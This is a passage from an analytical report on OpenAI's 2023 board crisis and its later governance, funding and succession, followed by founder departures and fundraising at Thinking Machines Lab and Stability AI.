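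Evidence of peer pressure is mostly circumstantial. The signatories' names were visible, the count rose by the hour, and the senior managers who would decide people's next jobs had signed. The last 200 signatures are therefore weaker evidence of conviction than the first 200. But late signatories may not have felt any pressure from colleagues. Once most of a research team says it will leave, staying becomes a bad choice even for someone who liked the new arrangements, as the model of worker runs predicts.

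Nobody can know how many employees would actually have left. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility" of their threat to leave and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. She had no obvious reason to exaggerate Microsoft's importance, and her testimony is probably the best evidence of what moved the board.

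### Altman, the staff or the unexplained decision

Thrive's reported condition is the most direct evidence that investors' confidence depended on Altman himself. Thrive asked for his return, and it suspended the purchase when only a handful of people had resigned. The sale's prospects then improved with his on Saturday night, collapsed when he went to Microsoft and recovered when he came back.

The same sequence fits the view that investors were mainly afraid of losing the staff. On each of those dates, the chance that employees would stay rose and fell with the chance that Altman would return. Thrive could have seen the danger before any letter, since employees were already telling Altman on Friday that they would resign. Investors may have asked for Altman back because that was the quickest way to keep the other 700 employees. Nadella, Toner and Sutskever were on different sides of the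 dispute, but all three said they had feared a mass departure or the destruction of the company. None of them was a venture investor, but the venture investors' fear that OpenAI would become worthless makes sense only if they expected many people to leave. If OpenAI had kept its models, its researchers and tens of millions of users, it would have been worth something under almost any competent chief executive.

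A third possibility is that investors feared the board had removed a successful chief executive for lack of candour because it had found something terrible and undisclosed. Lightcap addressed this fear directly in a memo on Saturday morning, which should have helped the sale if the fear was the main obstacle. But pessimism about the sale persisted until news came of Altman's possible return. This counts only somewhat against the explanation, because Lightcap was not a director and people close to the board were still standing by its accusation on Sunday.

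The recovery of the share sale is further evidence that buyers were not seriously worried about Altman's honesty. When the sale resumed at an $86 billion valuation, nobody had yet investigated the accusation against him, and his reinstatement did not show whether it was true. Seriously worried buyers would have waited for the inquiry or asked for a lower price. Those who stayed in the deal apparently thought the accusation was false, or true but unlikely to cost them much.

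However, the unchanged price does not prove that investors valued OpenAI as highly as before, because buyers in a tender offer pay an agreed amount, which may be less than the most they would pay. A fund that valued OpenAI at $110 billion before the dismissal and $95 billion afterwards would have lowered its valuation by about a seventh, but would still buy at $86 billion. OpenAI's valuation had tripled since April, so it is plausible that some buyers would have paid more than the agreed price.

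The sale's collapse could lead an observer to overestimate Altman's own importance, as some invented figures show. Suppose that on Monday investors thought OpenAI without Altman would be worth $70 billion if the staff stayed and $10 billion if they left. If investors put the chance of the staff leaving at 60%, they would have valued the company at $34 billion, down $52 billion from $86 billion the week before. Of that drop, $16 billion would be due to the loss of Altman and $36 billion to the expected loss of the staff. If the chance of a mass exit had been 10%, they would have valued the company at $64 billion, and the sale might have survived at a lower price.

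The events of November 2023 don't show how investors would have treated an OpenAI that lost Altman but kept its staff, because neither interim chief executive lasted long enough. Murati was in charge for about two days, spent part of them trying to rehire Altman, and then signed the letter against the board. Shear took over as nearly all the staff were threatening to leave. The directors had given Murati less than a day to prepare and told the largest investor almost nothing. An investor who refused to buy in those circumstances was rejecting a company with no settled leader, and might have bought shares in one with a good successor.

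The expected departure of the staff probably explains most of the collapse in confidence, and Altman probably mattered largely because he could take them with him. This is still key-person dependence in practice, because the company would have lost most of its value if he had left with them. But it is a different problem from having a chief executive whose decisions nobody else could make. The damage depends on how the chief executive leaves and whether a rival is ready to hire everybody. The episode therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if Altman died, or retired with the staff's support.

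### OpenAI's funding since

OpenAI's valuation has risen about fourteenfold since the share sale.

| Date | Basis | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Tender offer of $300 million | $29 billion |
| November 2023 | Price agreed in the Thrive tender offer | $86 billion |
| October 2025 | Implied by the value of Microsoft's stake | about $500 billion |
| May 2026 | Figure given at the time of the Musk trial | $852 billion |
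| November 2026 | Funding round, first $11 billion paid | $1.25 trillion |

The 2025 figure comes from People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft-OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*, which put Microsoft's 27% stake at about $135 billion. Part of the later growth is cash that investors put in, well over $130 billion in 2026, so someone who held shares from 2023 has gained less than fourteenfold. The price also varied with the terms. Chernova reports in *Thrive invested $1B in OpenAI in 2025 at a $285B valuation* that OpenAI was separately seeking money at $830 billion when Thrive made that investment. Chernova's sources compared the deal to a call option, a right to buy later at a price fixed in advance.

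This record rules out lasting damage large enough to keep investors away. It can't show how much investors value Altman, because he has been chief executive throughout. The mass departure of staff also never happened, so the continued investment is consistent both with the view that Altman is important and with the view that the staff mattered most.

Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and led its research, left in May 2024, and the company went on to raise far larger sums than before. Investors evidently tolerated the loss of a celebrated scientist when hundreds of others did not follow him. This gives a little support to the view that in November 2023 they were frightened by the number of people who might leave together. But OpenAI's revenue was growing so fast in those years that it could have hidden considerable harm from any one departure.

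Investors also gained better terms, which complicates the comparison with 2023. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring replaced profit shares with ordinary equity and removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. A buyer in 2026 therefore got a more valuable claim on the company than a buyer in 2023, even if both expected the same profits and had the same opinion of its chief executive.

Microsoft responded to the episode partly by depending less on OpenAI. In February 2024 it published principles for a "broad array of AI partnerships", and its president, Brad Smith, described its growing support for open-source developers as a "big change", according to Axios' *Microsoft shifts AI focus off Sam Altman* (2024). Microsoft had business reasons to do this anyway, and regulators were watching its position in AI. It also kept investing in OpenAI, joining the $122 billion round in March 2026, as Deutscher reported.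 An investor worried about a key person can keep buying shares while finding other suppliers, and the company's valuation will reflect only the share purchases.

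## OpenAI's board: the power to dismiss and the power to replace

OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 without anyone's permission. But the dismissal did not last, because they never found a replacement whom the staff, the investors and Microsoft would all accept. Altman said on a podcast in 2024 that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure in its own right. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that a lawyer for Elon Musk played the clip in court in May 2026.

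Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, and former directors and executives had to explain their actions under oath. Few of them were neutral. Altman was defending his job. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had lost their board seats when he returned, and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, had founded her own AI company. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, had also founded one, but he still held a stake in OpenAI. He valued it at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The stake gave him a reason not to damage OpenAI, which makes his criticism of Altman somewhat more credible.

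### Four votes out of six

The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the president, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

In a deposition on 1 October 2025, reproduced in part in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He didn't think it was feasible until several directors had left in quick succession, after which most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. Four of the six directors then voted to dismiss him. Two more Altman allies on the board would have tied the vote.

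The vacancies made the dismissal possible, but they also meant that it depended on four directors who had hardly worked together. Sutskever said he had rarely dealt with Toner and McCauley. At least once that autumn, he had also told Altman that he supported removing Toner from the board because of an article she had published in October, which he remembered as praising Anthropic and thought was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. By the Monday after the dismissal, he had switched to supporting Altman.

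### What the directors held against Altman

Sutskever set out his case in a 52-page memo to the three outside directors, who had already discussed the subject with him. In it, he accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought the right response was "Termination". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

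The memo alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about a colleague's opinion on whether the GPT-4 Turbo model had to go before an internal safety board. It also alleged that Altman had told Sutskever and a fellow researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever testified at the trial that such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", 97.9 WEVE reports.

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the directors described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Toner had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report that this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She concluded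 that Altman did not want to help the directors supervise him.

Shivon Zilis, who was also a director when ChatGPT came out, said the entire board had been extremely concerned that nobody told it about the release beforehand. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she isn't an independent witness, but she and Toner agree on this point.

McCauley described the directors' doubts as "buckets of concerns", which included lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she had been cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's structure when she joined the board in 2018, because it was meant to resist pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. An ordinary board can also look at the share price and the views of large shareholders, whereas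 OpenAI's directors were judging progress towards a mission, and for that they depended heavily on what Altman told them.

Murati testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he was "creating chaos". Yet she wanted him to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said the same problems continued after he came back.

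### Altman's answer

Altman denied under oath that the board had fired him for lying. He attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). "I was not trying to deceive the board," he told the jury, and he said he felt bad about the misunderstandings. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, then named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he wasn't aware of their testimony but did not agree with it.

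The four witnesses were not fully independent of one another, which makes their four-to-one majority less conclusive. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and he "fully believed" what she told him. He wrote in the memo, for example, that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, then the chief operating officer. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, or asked the colleague whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone before the safety board.

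The memo suggested several people the directors might want to question. Sutskever did not recall discussing with the other directors whether to interview these people. He said it "didn't occur" to him to speak to them himself, and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. The complaint about ChatGPT's release is better supported, because Toner and Zilis were describing their own experience as directors.

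### After the vote

Fortune (2023) reported that the directors had publicly accused Altman of a lack of candour that hindered the board's work, but had given no examples. The most detailed evidence came from Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive, and they may have withheld it because publishing it would have exposed her.

Murati had supplied much of the evidence, but she was among those who pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully. She later testified that they had not followed "a process that could be trusted". Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished memo. If he had, she did not think it explained the decision.

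Because the directors stayed silent, employees also heard only Altman's side. McCauley and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". The board had no plan for this, and Sutskever said he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

The directors then appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and both helped to bring Altman back. The first, Murati, exchanged texts with Altman while he was out of office and at one point told him that things were "very bad". In a message OpenAI published when Altman returned, he thanked her successor, Emmett Shear, for a "key and constructive role" in his return.

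According to Sutskever, the directors briefly considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Toner told the other directors about the proposal on the Saturday or Sunday, but Sutskever didn't know which side had suggested it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela joined a call with the board and were enthusiastic. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not identify. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but the other directors were much more supportive.

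A merger would have supplied an experienced chief executive with his own researchers and models. The directors could dismiss a chief executive without Microsoft, but a merger would probably have needed its consent, because Microsoft could veto mergers under its 2019 agreement. Zilis remembered Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Microsoft supplied the computers that any successor would have had to rely on, and it was offering jobs to the OpenAI employees who used them.

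The directors' remaining option was to let the company fail. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and he remembered her putting it even more directly. Directors who believe this can ignore a threat by the staff to leave, but the board did not agree on it. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

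When the board agreed to reinstate Altman, most of the damage was still only threatened. He wrote to employees that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer. The three researchers who had resigned on the first evening had come back. The directors were responding to what they expected to happen the following week, and nobody can know how much of it would have happened.

### The WilmerHale review

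The settlement included an independent review of the dismissal. The new board chose two of its members to oversee it, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. They hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents before finishing in March 2024.

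OpenAI's published summary of WilmerHale's review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust between him and the directors. WilmerHale found that the directors' public statement accurately described their decision and reasons. This means they did believe Altman had not been candid, but not necessarily that they were right. They also expected his dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise OpenAI.

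WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but had hurried, without warning any of the people most affected, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because a board may lawfully dismiss a chief executive for conduct that doesn't require dismissal.

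The finding most important to investors was that the board's decision did not arise from concerns about OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The finding came after the share sale had gone through, so it could not have affected the sale.

The summary also said that concerns about product safety or security had not caused the dismissal, even though a memo had discussed the safety board and GPT-4 Turbo. The most likely explanation is that the directors were worried about whether Altman told the truth about the safety review but had not concluded that the model itself was dangerous.

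OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's report. The summary of it listed several things that the dismissal was not about, but gave no example of what had destroyed the directors' trust. The public learned the contents of Sutskever's memo mainly through Musk's lawsuit. Zilis testified that her biggest concern about the affair was the failure to tell the public what had really happened.

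Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and they recommended keeping him based on the review's findings. A different committee might have published more about the review. Sutskever, who had little incentive to flatter the new board, said he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence, but he had not been involved closely enough in the investigation to judge its quality.

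### Overpowered, careless or badly designed

People who accept these facts still disagree about what went wrong. Some think the directors had good reasons but lost because of financial pressure. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that choosing and judging the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important duties. He said a board should not tolerate a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information, and may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, and he assumed they would prove their version of events. But his point about information is strong. Directors who can't rely on what a chief executive tells them can't safely wait for proof of a particular harm, because they might never hear of it.

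In this account, OpenAI's board did its duty, and the stalled share sale and Microsoft's job offers then made it too costly for the staff to accept the result. But some of the people who wanted Altman back shared the board's low opinion of him. Murati had complained about him for months, and Sutskever testified that he was not worried that weekend about losing his shares. Both said they feared for the company's survival. Altman's conduct also did not require the directors to remove him, so they could have tried something milder first, such as filling the vacancies with more experienced people. They might answer that Altman would have resisted that too.

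Others think the board was entitled to remove Altman but handled it badly. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone for a year, said the process was "rushed" and the board was inexperienced in board matters. The directors relied on evidence nobody had checked and gave almost no warning to the people whose help they would need.

The need for secrecy is a reasonable defence of how the board prepared to dismiss Altman. If the directors had interviewed a dozen executives or sounded out investors, he would have heard of it, and he might have stopped them because neither side had a vote to spare. But secrecy doesn't explain why the board said so little afterwards, when Altman already knew and it no longer needed surprise.

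The remaining view is that no board could have made this structure work. The directors had legal control of a company that depended on people with other interests for its money, computers and staff. They could dismiss Altman but couldn't make anyone work for his successor. Altman's remark about a governance failure fits this view, though he gained from that failure.

But every board depends on staff who can quit, and many still manage to replace a founder. OpenAI's structure did not require the directors to leave board seats empty or to act without a willing successor. They also still had some power when they gave in. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman did not immediately get his back, and the company agreed to an outside review.

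The evidence that the board was careless is the most direct, because it comes from a director who voted for the dismissal as well as from Murati and WilmerHale. It is less clear whether a careful board would have succeeded. A fuller explanation and a replacement chief executive who wanted the job might have kept more of the staff, and therefore the investors. But Microsoft could still have hired anyone who preferred to leave.

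### Who can remove Altman now

Altman testified that he was angry and at first did not want to return. He then agreed to "run back into the burning building" if the old directors left and a stable new board that "would work with me" took over. The new board initially consisted of Taylor as chair, Summers and D'Angelo. Microsoft got a non-voting observer.

Musk's lawsuit alleged that Microsoft had helped engineer the takeover of the board. Altman had exchanged texts with Nadella about possible directors, and at the trial Molo pressed him about having cleared the new board with Microsoft. Altman's lawyer then had him clarify that the outgoing directors had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed their successors. Both accounts can be accurate, since the outgoing directors made the appointments while Altman and Microsoft influenced whom they could choose.

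In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors, bringing it to seven members. The new directors were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Their senior experience in large organisations answered the complaint about inexperience. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, created new board committees and opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline could matter most in a future dispute. Murati's complaints had reached the board through Sutskever, but staff can now use the hotline to reach it without going through an executive.

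Investors next used their money to change OpenAI's structure. According to press reports at the time, those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if the company did not convert its commercial arm within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led the following year's round, could reduce its contribution if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025. In 2023 Thrive could only hold up a payment to employees, whereas these investors could withhold or reclaim funding for the company itself, under conditions agreed in advance. The reported conditions concerned OpenAI's legal form, not who ran it.

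In October 2025, OpenAI completed the conversion of its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, and Microsoft held 27%. The Foundation kept control. OpenAI said at the time that the Foundation would appoint the company's directors and could replace them.

Today, the company's board can dismiss Altman, and if it won't, the Foundation can replace the company's directors. Microsoft and the other shareholders can't vote him out. But the Foundation is not very independent of the company, because Taylor chairs both boards and Altman is chief executive of both organisations. Molo asked Altman whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line. Altman resisted the question for a while, then answered, "I have no present intent of doing so." The question was partly rhetorical, since the other directors would make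 the decision. One of them is D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and was still on the board in July 2026, according to Palazzolo (2026).

It is unclear whether a dismissal would be more likely to last now than in 2023. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees by Palazzolo's count, up from roughly 700 then. Microsoft's 2023 estimate for hiring the whole staff worked out to about $36 million a person. At that rate, hiring everyone now would cost more than $160 billion. A rival is unlikely to offer that much, but hiring a few hundred researchers might be enough to do OpenAI serious harm.

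In other ways the directors have less freedom than the board had in 2023. A pause in funding would now threaten OpenAI's computing commitments as well as its employees' share sales. The directors also have more reason to worry about the share price, because the Foundation's own wealth is at stake. OpenAI's lawyer told the court that the Foundation's holding was worth about $200 billion. If dismissing Altman cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, the Foundation would lose $40 billion on paper, some of which it had hoped to spend on its mission.

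### Musk's attempt to have a court remove him

A court could also have forced Altman out. Musk sought the removal of Altman and Brockman, along with about $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, payable to the nonprofit, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026). Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he also wanted the court to undo the 2025 conversion.

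On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury therefore did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, it also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped them, or whether Musk had forfeited his case by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff, as OpenAI argued. The verdict also does not settle whether Altman was honest with his board, which jurors had spent days hearing about.

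Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because Musk's deadline to sue was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Even if the appeal succeeded, Musk would still have to win on the claims the jury never reached and then persuade a judge to order Altman's removal.

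Investors did not act as if they feared that result. They put $122 billion into OpenAI in March 2026, weeks before a trial in which the company could in principle have lost its chief executive and its legal structure. On 8 June, three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) had said the verdict could clear the way for a listing. The timing suggests that the lawsuit had been an obstacle to listing, but OpenAI may have planned to file in June anyway.

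The March round is weak evidence that investors thought Altman replaceable. Suppose they saw a 5% chance that the court would remove him and expected his removal to cut OpenAI's value by 20%. They would have valued the company 1% lower, a discount of about $8.5 billion at the $852 billion valuation current during the trial. Nobody outside the negotiations could detect a discount of that size. Even a visible price change after the verdict would not have shown what Altman alone was worth, because it would also have reflected the damages and the threat to the conversion.

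### Who would take over

In his message to staff in November 2023, Altman wrote that the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me". He added that one way to judge a chief executive is by how they pick and train potential successors, and that he was doing better on this than he had realised. The team's readiness was untested, because its members had threatened to resign unless he came back and had spent the five days after his dismissal trying to get him reinstated.

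The first two people he named were Murati and Lightcap. Murati has since left. Lightcap was chief operating officer until April 2026, when he moved to special projects as two other top executives went on medical leave, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). In August he announced that he was leaving too. Fortune (2026) reported that he had joined in 2018 and built the first versions of several OpenAI teams, including finance, legal and partnerships. People who know how those teams work are valuable to any new chief executive, especially one who arrives suddenly.

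*Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Altman described an unconventional succession plan to Forbes in February 2026, one that reflected his belief in how far AI could eventually go. The plan does not tell investors which person would run OpenAI next month if Altman fell ill or the board dismissed him.

Brockman, a co-founder and the company's president, is the most obvious internal candidate if Altman has to be replaced after an illness or an accident. But he reports to Altman and spends most of his time writing code, according to Palazzolo. He also resigned within hours when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, so a board that dismissed Altman again could hardly count on him. It could ask Taylor, who has helped to run a much larger company than the OpenAI of 2023, to step in temporarily. He might not want to stay, since he has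 also co-founded his own AI company, Sierra.

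## Founder departures at other AI companies

OpenAI never had to raise money without Sam Altman, because he returned within five days. Other AI companies have permanently lost a chief executive or most of their founders, and their investors had to decide whether to keep funding them. Comparing these cases requires knowing who left each company and why, what funding it was seeking, what happened to the price, amount and terms of that funding, and what else changed in the same months.

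### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, who had been OpenAI's interim chief executive for two days in 2023, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Her co-founders were John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. Twenty of its first 30 or so researchers came from OpenAI, according to Contrary Research.

Thinking Machines had no product when it sought $2 billion that spring. Stock markets were falling steeply, and Garfinkle (2025) thought it seemed impossible for anyone except perhaps Murati to raise so much. She raised the money in July. The pre-money valuation was $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025), so the post-money valuation was $12 billion and investors bought about a sixth of the company. Andreessen Horowitz led the round,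 and The American Bazaar lists Nvidia, Accel, Cisco and AMD among the other investors.

These investors also accepted that they couldn't outvote Murati. She controls the board's vote on major corporate decisions, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports*. Press reports in 2025 said her vote equals those of all the other directors combined, plus one. On a board with four other directors, she would have five votes out of nine. This protects her from the kind of dismissal Altman suffered, but it doesn't stop a co-founder from resigning.

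#### The exits and the failed round

Meta was the first to try to recruit the company's researchers. In August 2025 it approached more than a dozen of them, reportedly offering Tulloch alone $1.5 billion over several years. According to Contrary Research, they all refused at first, but Tulloch accepted later that year.

The company still sought a much higher valuation after his exit. In November it was in early talks at a valuation of about $50 billion, and some people put the figure at $55 billion or $60 billion, according to Reuters' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines seeks $50 billion valuation in funding talks* (2025). It wanted up to $5 billion in cash, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars in new funding*. The $50 billion valuation was more than four times July's. In the four months between, the company had launched one product, Tinker,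 a tool that lets customers adapt existing AI models.

On Wednesday 14 January 2026, while the funding round was still open, Murati told a staff meeting that she had dismissed Zoph, the chief technology officer. Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team, resigned by Slack message before the meeting ended, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. OpenAI announced shortly afterwards that it had hired all three. Two more researchers left the next day.

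The two sides disagree about why Zoph left. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites one report that Murati told staff Zoph had behaved unethically. The Decoder cites another that she blamed poor performance and conversations with competitors. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, wrote that he had told Murati on Monday he was thinking of leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics. She also said the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks". If so, OpenAI was already recruiting him when Murati dismissed him, and his departure was closer to a poaching than a dismissal.

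The others probably left for several reasons. A former OpenAI researcher who was in touch with the staff told Kahn and Goldman that it was mostly money. Established companies could offer large cash salaries, or shares that employees could sell within months. Shares in Thinking Machines might be worth more, but nobody knew when employees could sell them. Thinking Machines also had less computing power, and some staff had been frustrated that they didn't know what the company planned to build.

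The same researcher guessed that Simo had seen a chance to damage the company's fundraising. The tactic could work, since a few visible exits can start a worker run of the kind Hoffmann and Vladimirov describe. Some of the company's backers were "rattled" that week, according to a report in The Information that The Decoder cites.

The $50 billion round never closed, and The Next Web gives the departures as part of the reason. But even if every founder had stayed, an investor could easily have refused to pay four times July's price for a company with one product and no model of its own. The slow fundraising may also have contributed to the departures, since employees who hear that a round is going slowly have less reason to wait for their shares to pay off.

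#### New money, and new departures

Two months later, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that Nvidia had made "a significant investment" in it. The company also agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest computer systems. Neither side disclosed the amount, and it was unclear whether the deal changed the valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive had estimated the year before that a gigawatt of computing cost about $50 billion to build, two-thirds of it for graphics processors, which Nvidia sells. Nvidia therefore stood to gain about $33 billion in sales if the whole gigawatt was built. The investment shows that Thinking Machines could still raise cash after January, but it is weak evidence of what an investor that wasn't also a supplier would have paid.

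Murati hired Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the widely used programming library PyTorch, to run the technical work. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). The company gives Inkling away and earns its revenue from Tinker, whose customers include the hedge fund Bridgewater (Fortune, 2026).

Weng stepped down the same month because of her health, The Next Web reports, and OpenAI hired her two days later. Only Murati and Schulman remained of the six co-founders. Business Insider had earlier counted about 13 departures from the founding team, according to The American Bazaar. Yet total headcount had more than quadrupled, to over 150.

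In September the company was seeking money again. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion* first reported a round of at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. It later revised the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion, according to The Next Web, with Accel leading and Nvidia supplying about half. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which was briefing its own investors and had good reason to favor a high valuation. The company planned to spend the money on training models, renting computers and hiring, according to PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*.

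#### Did the round close?

Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab opened a $5 billion round at a $40 billion pre-money valuation on 5 November 2026, according to DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, a short Chinese item that DoNews labels as machine-generated. A day later, Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* still described the company as preparing to raise the money. There was no report by early December 2026 that it had done so.

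*Thinking Machines*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, still listed a valuation of $12 billion and total funding of $2 billion after the November announcements. This is only weak evidence that the new round hasn't closed, since the total also leaves out whatever Nvidia paid in March. But until someone announces a closing, $40 billion is only the price the company hopes to get.

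#### Reading the price

If the round closes at $40 billion, the valuation will be 20% below the $50 billion the company wanted a year earlier, provided both figures are pre-money. If the $50 billion included $5 billion of new cash, the comparable figure is $45 billion and the drop is 11%. The valuation would be a third below the $60 billion that some people mentioned.

The lower valuation makes only a small difference to ownership. Raising $5 billion at a $40 billion pre-money valuation means selling 11.1% of the company, while a $50 billion valuation would have meant selling 9.1%. The lost year may have hurt the company more than giving up the extra two percentage points, because rivals were buying chips and hiring researchers throughout it.

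Valuations of other AI companies were rising, however, and an event study would subtract that rise. OpenAI's valuation went from about $500 billion in October 2025 to $1.25 trillion in November 2026. If Thinking Machines had grown at the same rate from $50 billion, it would now be seeking a valuation of $125 billion. This comparison is far too crude to use as an estimate, since no one ever invested at the $50 billion valuation and OpenAI's revenue had grown quickly. Still, it suggests that a 20% drop is at the low end of what the company may have lost.

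Thinking Machines' business had also improved in the meantime. The Next Web reports that one of The Information's reporters put its annualised revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars, while another outlet put it at more than $100 million. On the day the new round was reported, the company released a second-generation model, described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Sacra notes that this model scored 31 on an index of AI capability, 18 points above its small predecessor. These improvements should have raised the price, so either the departures lowered it considerably or $50 billion was never realistic, and the evidence fits both explanations.

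The proposed buyers don't settle it, since Accel and Nvidia already own shares and Nvidia is also the main supplier.

#### A team can matter even when the chief executive stays

Murati remained chief executive throughout and kept her voting power, yet the resignations in January still bothered investors. Evidently they were paying for the researchers as well as for her, or they took the resignations as a sign that she couldn't keep her staff.

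If the problem was losing the researchers themselves, the company could hire others, and Chintala's arrival and two generations of models suggest that it partly did. If investors doubted Murati's leadership, they would want a new chief executive, but her vote lets her block that. Their only option would be to refuse to invest, as it was for Thrive during OpenAI's crisis. A founder's control can therefore make a company more fragile when other people's departures cause investors to lose faith in the founder.

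### Stability AI, Safe Superintelligence and xAI

Stability AI raised new funding after its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March 2024. The London company, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, had raised $101 million in 2022 at a valuation of about $1 billion, but it was running out of cash. The press reported revenue below $5 million for the first quarter of 2024, a loss above $30 million and unpaid bills near $100 million. The investment firm Coatue, one of its main backers, had called for Mostaque to resign months before he did.

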